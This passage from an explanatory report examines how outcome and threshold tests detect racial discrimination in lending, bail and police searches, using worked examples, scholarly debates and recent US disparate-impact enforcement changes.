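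Bhutta and colleagues then used differences between lenders to test whether hidden risk could explain the remaining gap in denials. If minority applicants are riskier in ways the data omit, lenders that are strict about those risks should deny more minority applicants, while lenders that ignore those risks should show no gap. They measured strictness by how readily a lender denied white applicants with given records. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero.

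Prejudiced lenders might also be strict, which would produce the same pattern. But loans from stricter lenders also performed better than the recorded facts would predict, which suggests these lenders were responding to real risks. Bhutta and colleagues found only small unexplained gaps in interest rates, 1 basis point (0.01 percentage points) for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. They did find evidence that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, such as closing their loans late more often. A test based on approvals, defaults or profits would miss this.

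## What a difference in thresholds shows about discrimination

The methods described so far are meant to recover hidden thresholds, or at least to show which group faces the stricter one. Even if an analyst knew exactly how the marginal cases in each group turn out, a gap between the groups could still reflect prejudice, a mistake about risk, or a consideration the analyst never sees.

### Considerations hidden from the analyst

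Canay and colleagues study a bail judge who releases a defendant if the expected misconduct is no greater than a cutoff. The cutoff is the highest risk the judge will accept, so a lower cutoff is stricter. For a defendant of race $r$ with other characteristics $v$, it has three parts:

$$\tau(r,v) = c(r,v) + \lambda(r,v) + \beta(r,v)$$

The term $c$ is the cost of detaining the defendant, such as a lost job, and $\lambda$ is the judge's error, the true risk minus the judge's estimate of it. The term $\beta$ is the judge's taste for releasing that kind of defendant, and prejudice in Becker's sense would appear here.

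If the cutoff depends only on race, the gap in misconduct between marginal white and marginal Black defendants equals the gap in cutoffs, so the outcome test works. If the cutoff also varies with something the judge sees but the analyst doesn't, Canay and colleagues prove that the gap in misconduct can be positive, negative or zero, whether or not the judge is biased.

Suppose a judge tries to keep people from losing their jobs. The judge accepts a risk of misconduct of up to 30 percent from any employed defendant, and lowers that limit by 2 points for each month a defendant has been out of work. The risk is 10 percent for employed white defendants and 2 percent for employed Black defendants. In both groups it rises by 2 points for each month out of work, and the judge estimates these risks correctly.

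| Months out of work | Judge's cutoff | Risk, white defendants | Risk, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 percent | 16 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 12 percent |
| 7 | 16 percent | 24 percent | 16 percent |
| 9 | 12 percent | 28 percent | 20 percent |

The judge releases white defendants who have been out of work for up to five months and Black defendants for up to seven. Marginal white defendants have a 20 percent risk and marginal Black defendants a 16 percent risk, so the outcome test indicates bias against Black defendants. Yet the judge applies the same risk cutoff to both races at every length of unemployment.

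The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose that Black defendants' risk is 8 points higher than white defendants' instead of 8 points lower, and that the judge sets the cutoff for Black defendants 8 points lower than for white defendants at every length of unemployment. The marginal Black defendant has then been out of work for one month and has a 20 percent risk, the same as the marginal white defendant. The test finds no discrimination, although the judge is stricter with every Black defendant.

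Neither example requires unemployment rates to differ by race. Canay and colleagues emphasise this because analysts usually worry only about hidden factors that are correlated with race. If other facts also affected risk, employment records would help by letting the analyst compare marginal defendants who had been out of work equally long.

The assumption that decision makers weigh nothing else is more plausible in some fields than in others. Canay and colleagues think it may suit loan officers, whose employers measure and reward a clear objective. It suits bail judges less well, because under professional guidance they should consider the hardship of detention as well as the risk of misconduct. It may also fail in college admissions, where a college might accept the children of alumni with weaker prospects of graduating because it expects donations.

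### Bias at the margin

The criticism applies directly to the study of bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) reply in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* that the dispute is about the definition of bias. They call a judge biased against Black defendants if the judge accepts a higher risk from the marginal white defendant than from the marginal Black defendant, even if the two defendants differ in other ways. By that definition, the judge who protects jobs is biased, and the outcome test can't be wrong about it.

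Canay and colleagues object that Becker's theory concerned prejudice against workers who were otherwise identical. Arnold and colleagues' published bail study had also defined bias by comparing defendants with the same characteristics, and they changed the definition after the criticism.

They defend the new definition with an example. Defendants are 99 percent Black in one zip code and 1 percent Black in another, and zip code is unrelated to misconduct. A judge who dislikes Black people applies a stricter standard to everyone from the mostly Black zip code. White and Black defendants from the same zip code face the same cutoff, so this judge would not count as discriminating under a definition that compares only otherwise identical defendants.

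The outcome test would not. If the cutoffs are 10 and 30 percent, and the two zip codes have equal numbers of marginal defendants whose racial makeup matches that of their zip code, marginal Black defendants have a risk of about 10 percent and marginal white defendants about 30 percent. Arnold and colleagues point out that this conduct is illegal in the United States. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes because, although the law didn't mention race, it had a racially discriminatory purpose and effect.

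Arnold and colleagues also object that a definition requiring bias against all Black defendants would miss a judge who is harsh only towards poor ones, even if they were 99 percent of the Black defendants in court. The later version of the criticism addresses this objection by adding a category of local bias, for judges who are stricter with some Black defendants than with white defendants and equally strict with the rest.

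The zip code example is harder to answer. It shows that comparing otherwise identical people can miss real discrimination, while the unemployment example shows that comparing marginal cases can suggest discrimination when the judge had a different aim. The two judges differ in their reasons, which can't be inferred from the outcomes of marginal cases.

### Departures from accurate prediction

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, interprets the test more modestly. A judge engages in accurate statistical discrimination if the decisions could have come from correctly predicting misconduct, using race and some other information, and applying one cutoff to everyone. Hull defines racial bias as any departure from this standard. A gap between races in marginal outcomes proves such a departure, even if the analyst doesn't know what information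 the judge used.

This avoids a difficulty in the approach of Canay and colleagues, which requires the analyst to specify the judge's information, at least in principle. Suppose a judge forgets to ask some defendants about their families, and so predicts less precisely than the full facts would allow. If the predictions are right on average and the cutoff is the same for everyone, Hull would clear the judge. But the judge's cutoff varies from case to case when measured against the full facts, so Canay and colleagues would count the test as uninformative.

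Hull's result also shows that the test reveals little about motive. In the table above, the judge releases white defendants with a risk of up to 20 percent and Black defendants with a risk of up to 16 percent. Another judge who ignored jobs and simply set a lower cutoff for Black defendants would make the same decisions. Hull therefore describes what a judge's behaviour is consistent with and does not infer the judge's intent.

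An analyst can partly check whether decision makers rank people by risk. If they do, each additional person they release should be riskier than the last. If the additional people are no riskier, the decision makers have misjudged the risk or are pursuing another goal. Hull derives this check, as do Canay and colleagues. But the judge who protects jobs would pass it, so passing doesn't show that risk was the only consideration.

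Hull's interpretation works best where the decision maker has one narrow task. If the law tells a judge to weigh the harm of detention, it may require the judge to depart from ranking defendants by misconduct alone. Calling that departure racial bias would then be misleading.

### Severity, safety and cost

Police officers also weigh more than the chance of finding something. In the model of Knowles and colleagues, an officer's threshold is the cost of a search divided by the value of a find. If finding a gun is worth 20 times the cost of a search and finding a little marijuana is worth 5 times the cost, the threshold is a 5 percent chance for guns and a 20 percent chance for marijuana.

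If 80 of 100 marginal searches of white drivers are for marijuana and 20 are for guns, 17 will succeed. If 40 of 100 marginal searches of Black drivers are for marijuana and 60 are for guns, 11 will succeed. The officer applies the same standards to both races, but the marginal success rates differ by 6 percentage points.

When records list the suspected offence, researchers can compare thresholds separately for each one. The threshold test of New York stops used only those in which officers said they suspected a weapon, so a difference in thresholds is less likely to come from differences in the severity of the suspected offences. But officers may be quicker to say they suspect a gun when the person is Black, and a difference in severity that looks neutral would then partly reflect bias.

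Officer safety raises a similar difficulty. An officer alone at night may reasonably frisk someone on weaker suspicion than an officer with a partner. This could explain a racial gap in thresholds if officers more often meet Black pedestrians in dangerous circumstances. It wouldn't justify a gap that exists because officers feel more threatened by Black people in the same circumstances.

Searches may also take less time where there are many police. Suppose a find is worth 100 minutes of an officer's time, and a search takes 5 minutes where other officers are nearby and 15 minutes elsewhere. Officers should then search when the chance of a find is at least 5 percent in the first case and 15 percent in the second. If 70 percent of the marginal searches of Black drivers and 20 percent of those of white drivers take place in the heavily policed areas, the marginal searches succeed 8 percent of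 the time for Black drivers and 13 percent for white drivers. These rates differ even though officers in the same place apply the same threshold to both groups.

This explanation is weaker than it looks because the calculation counts the officers' time but not the time and dignity of the people they search, most of whom have nothing illegal. The low cost also results from the city's choice of where to send officers. If it sends them mostly to minority neighbourhoods, the search threshold will be lower across whole neighbourhoods. Gaebler and Goel prefer a pooled test for this pattern.

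Whether a lower search threshold is discriminatory depends partly on its cause. An analyst could compare neighbourhoods that have similar crime rates and police numbers but different racial mixes. A lower threshold in the mostly Black neighbourhoods would be strong evidence that crime and police numbers don't explain the difference. If the threshold were the same, the city might still have lacked good reasons for deploying officers as it did, but that can't be determined from search records.

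### Honest mistakes about risk

Suppose a judge applies a 20 percent cutoff to everyone but overestimates the risk of Black defendants by 5 points. The judge then releases Black defendants only if their true risk is 15 percent or less. A judge with accurate beliefs who deliberately set a 15 percent cutoff for Black defendants would make the same decisions. Hull notes that an experiment might distinguish the two judges, because one who is merely mistaken should decide differently after receiving accurate information.

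Mistakes unrelated to race can also produce a gap at the margin. Canay and colleagues cite research suggesting that bail judges overestimate the risk of misconduct by defendants who face a serious charge but have little criminal history. This error makes the cutoff on true risk vary from case to case, as the judge's concern for jobs did.

Algorithms misjudge risk too, as the audited lending platform did with Black borrowers and women. Hull shows that if an algorithm approves everyone below a fixed risk score, the gap in outcomes at the margin equals the calibration error at that score. Gaebler and Goel count such a gap as a double standard even when nobody intended it.

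### People missing from the records

Even a correctly estimated threshold describes only the people who came up for the decision. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police records omit everyone officers saw but didn't stop. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black and white people in the records aren't comparable.

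Suppose that officers see 100 assaults and 100 cases of jaywalking by people of each race. They stop everyone for assault, but stop jaywalkers only if they are Black. They use force in 20 percent of the assault stops of white people, 24 percent of the assault stops of Black people and 4 percent of the jaywalking stops. The records then show force in 20 percent of stops of white people (20 of 100) and 14 percent of stops of Black people (28 of 200). Officers appear gentler with Black people, even though they use force against them more often for the same offence and stop only them for jaywalking.

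Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York police records and found that estimates ignoring this selection greatly understate racial bias in the use of force. The size of the correction depends on the share of stops of minority civilians that officers made because of race, which Knox and colleagues put at about a third. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Corrigendum* later corrected a table whose estimates rely on that share.

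They also show that, under certain assumptions, an outcome test can give a minimum for the share of stops that were discriminatory. Suppose stops of white people find contraband 30 percent of the time and stops of Black people 20 percent. Suppose also that stops officers would have made regardless of race succeed 30 percent of the time in both groups, and that discriminatory stops never succeed. Then a third of the stops of Black people were discriminatory. If some discriminatory stops do succeed, the share must be larger. But assuming equal success rates brings back the infra-marginality problem, because even race-neutral stops can succeed at different rates in the two groups.

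Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that bias at an earlier stage needn't prevent an analyst from measuring bias at a later one. They consider a prosecutor who reads a report on each arrested person and decides whether to press charges. The quantity of interest is

$$E[C(b) - C(w) \mid M = 1]$$

where $M=1$ means that police arrested the person, and $C(b)$ and $C(w)$ are the prosecutor's decisions if the report describes the person as Black or as white. The arrests may be discriminatory, but they happen before the prosecutor sees the report.

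Their key assumption, subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race is unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make under either description. It fails if, for instance, prosecutors see witness statements that the analyst lacks, and these statements are more common in cases against white people.

In response, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) call this a knife-edge condition in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They argue that in policing it holds only if the bias from selective stops happens to cancel the bias from missing information. In the example above, officers would have to be equally violent towards jaywalkers and people who commit assault.

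The two sides have different cases in mind. The assumption is believable for a prosecutor who sees only a written report that the analyst also has, because the report distinguishes jaywalking from assault. It is much less so for an officer who stops a driver, forms an impression and then decides whether to search, because the impression affects both decisions and is not recorded. Gaebler and colleagues accept in principle that their framework can cover a single officer, but the prosecutor example supports it better.

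Outcome tests of searches don't require comparable groups, but biased stops still limit what they can show. If officers stop Black drivers without good reason and then apply the same standard to all stopped drivers when deciding whom to search, a test of the searches will show no discrimination. Knox and colleagues add that even a complete record of encounters would leave out earlier choices, such as the decision to send more officers to communities of colour.

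Lending records have the same gap. Suppose 100 white and 100 equally creditworthy Black customers ask a bank about a loan. All the white customers apply, and the bank approves 75. Its staff persuade the 40 riskiest Black customers not to apply, and it approves the other 60. In the bank's records, the approval rate is 75 percent for white applicants and 100 percent for Black applicants, although fewer Black customers got loans. The Black borrowers will also repay more often than the white borrowers, but the robust outcome test is inconclusive because Black applicants' recorded approval rate is higher.

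### Errors in recorded outcomes

Success rates can be biased if the records behind them are. Gaebler and Goel think police generally record contraband accurately, but warn that other outcomes may be less reliable. Rearrest, for example, is a doubtful measure of misconduct because it depends on where police look.

Suppose police catch 80 percent of the offences by released Black defendants and 50 percent of those by released white defendants. A judge who accepts a true risk of 12.5 percent from Black defendants and 20 percent from white defendants would have the same recorded offence rate, 10 percent, at both margins, so the outcome test would miss a large double standard.

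This kind of error doesn't weaken every finding. In Miami and Philadelphia, marginal white defendants were more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants. If police are more likely to catch Black defendants who reoffend, the true gap in reoffending is larger than the recorded gap in rearrests.

### Threshold gaps as legal evidence

US law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. A gap in thresholds matches neither exactly, as these hypothetical cases show:

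| Conduct | Gap at the margin? | Possible legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| An officer who dislikes Black drivers searches them on weaker suspicion | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| A lender uses race to predict default accurately and applies one cutoff | No | Disparate treatment |
| A race-blind model overestimates the risk of one group | Yes | Disparate impact |
| A bank refuses all small mortgages, which minority buyers seek more often, without a good business reason | Not necessarily | Disparate impact |

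The lender in the second row would pass a perfect outcome test. In their study of New York judges, Arnold and colleagues conclude that outcome tests therefore can't rule out all violations of US anti-discrimination law.

A gap in thresholds is relevant to disparate treatment because it suggests that ordinary predictions of risk don't explain the decisions. A plaintiff still needs evidence of intent, such as messages between officers, because an honest mistake could produce the same gap.

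In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a group. The defendant can then justify the practice by a legitimate need, and the plaintiff can answer that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. A benchmark test helps show the harm. An outcome test helps rebut the justification, since a bank would struggle to defend a rule as protection against default if the marginal minority borrowers it approves repay more often than the marginal white ones. A better-calibrated model could serve as the alternative practice.

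### Hit rates in court and police oversight

Courts and investigators have mostly used plain hit rates alongside other evidence. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the federal court noted that police seized weapons in 1.0 percent of stops of Black people, 1.1 percent of stops of Hispanic people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people. These rates alone would be weak evidence because any average success rate is ambiguous. The court also relied on police documents, testimony and regressions of stop rates.

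The ruling treated one form of statistical discrimination as illegal. The court found that the city had directed stops at racially defined groups because those groups appeared often in local descriptions of crime suspects, a practice it called indirect racial profiling. An outcome test would not detect this practice if officers used the suspect descriptions accurately and applied the same threshold to every group.

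The US Justice Department's 2015 investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri, reported that officers were more than twice as likely to search Black drivers as white drivers during vehicle stops, but found contraband 26 percent less often when they searched Black drivers. The higher search rate and the lower hit rate both suggest that officers applied a lower threshold to Black drivers, which is the pattern required by the robust outcome test, published ten years after the report. Together, the two rates are therefore stronger evidence of a lower threshold than the hit rates alone.

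Oversight bodies such as California's RIPA Board still publish hit rates. These are useful for deciding where to look further, but equal rates shouldn't end an inquiry.

### Disparate-impact enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025. The order's aim, as quoted on the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives, is "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible.

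In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has completed the change in its rules. The CFPB implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination by lenders, through Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, amends the regulation's provisions on disparate impact and on discouraging applicants. The regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026).

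The amended regulation states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, as law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains. The bureau published the rule on April 22, 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and it took effect on July 21. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, which makes it harder to act against a bank that talks minority customers out of applying.

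Under this reading, a race-blind model that holds one group to a higher standard by mistake doesn't violate the Act. A regulator who finds a gap in thresholds has to show intent, which is the hardest thing to prove from such a gap. Courts may read the Act differently. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes their response as unclear.

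Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which does allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) but set limits on such claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed on January 14, 2026 to remove its regulation on them. A later notice from HUD (2026) still described the removal as a proposal.

Removing the regulation would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD doesn't declare disparate impact claims legally invalid. Plaintiffs could still sue, but without HUD's rules on who must prove what.

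For police, the relevant law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department's Ferguson findings relied partly on its ban on unjustified disparate impact. On December 9, 2025, the department published a final rule that rescinds the disparate-impact provisions in its Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce those provisions since the Supreme Court's *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the rule removed the main way to use them against police departments.

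State law still offers other routes. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and other fields (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026).
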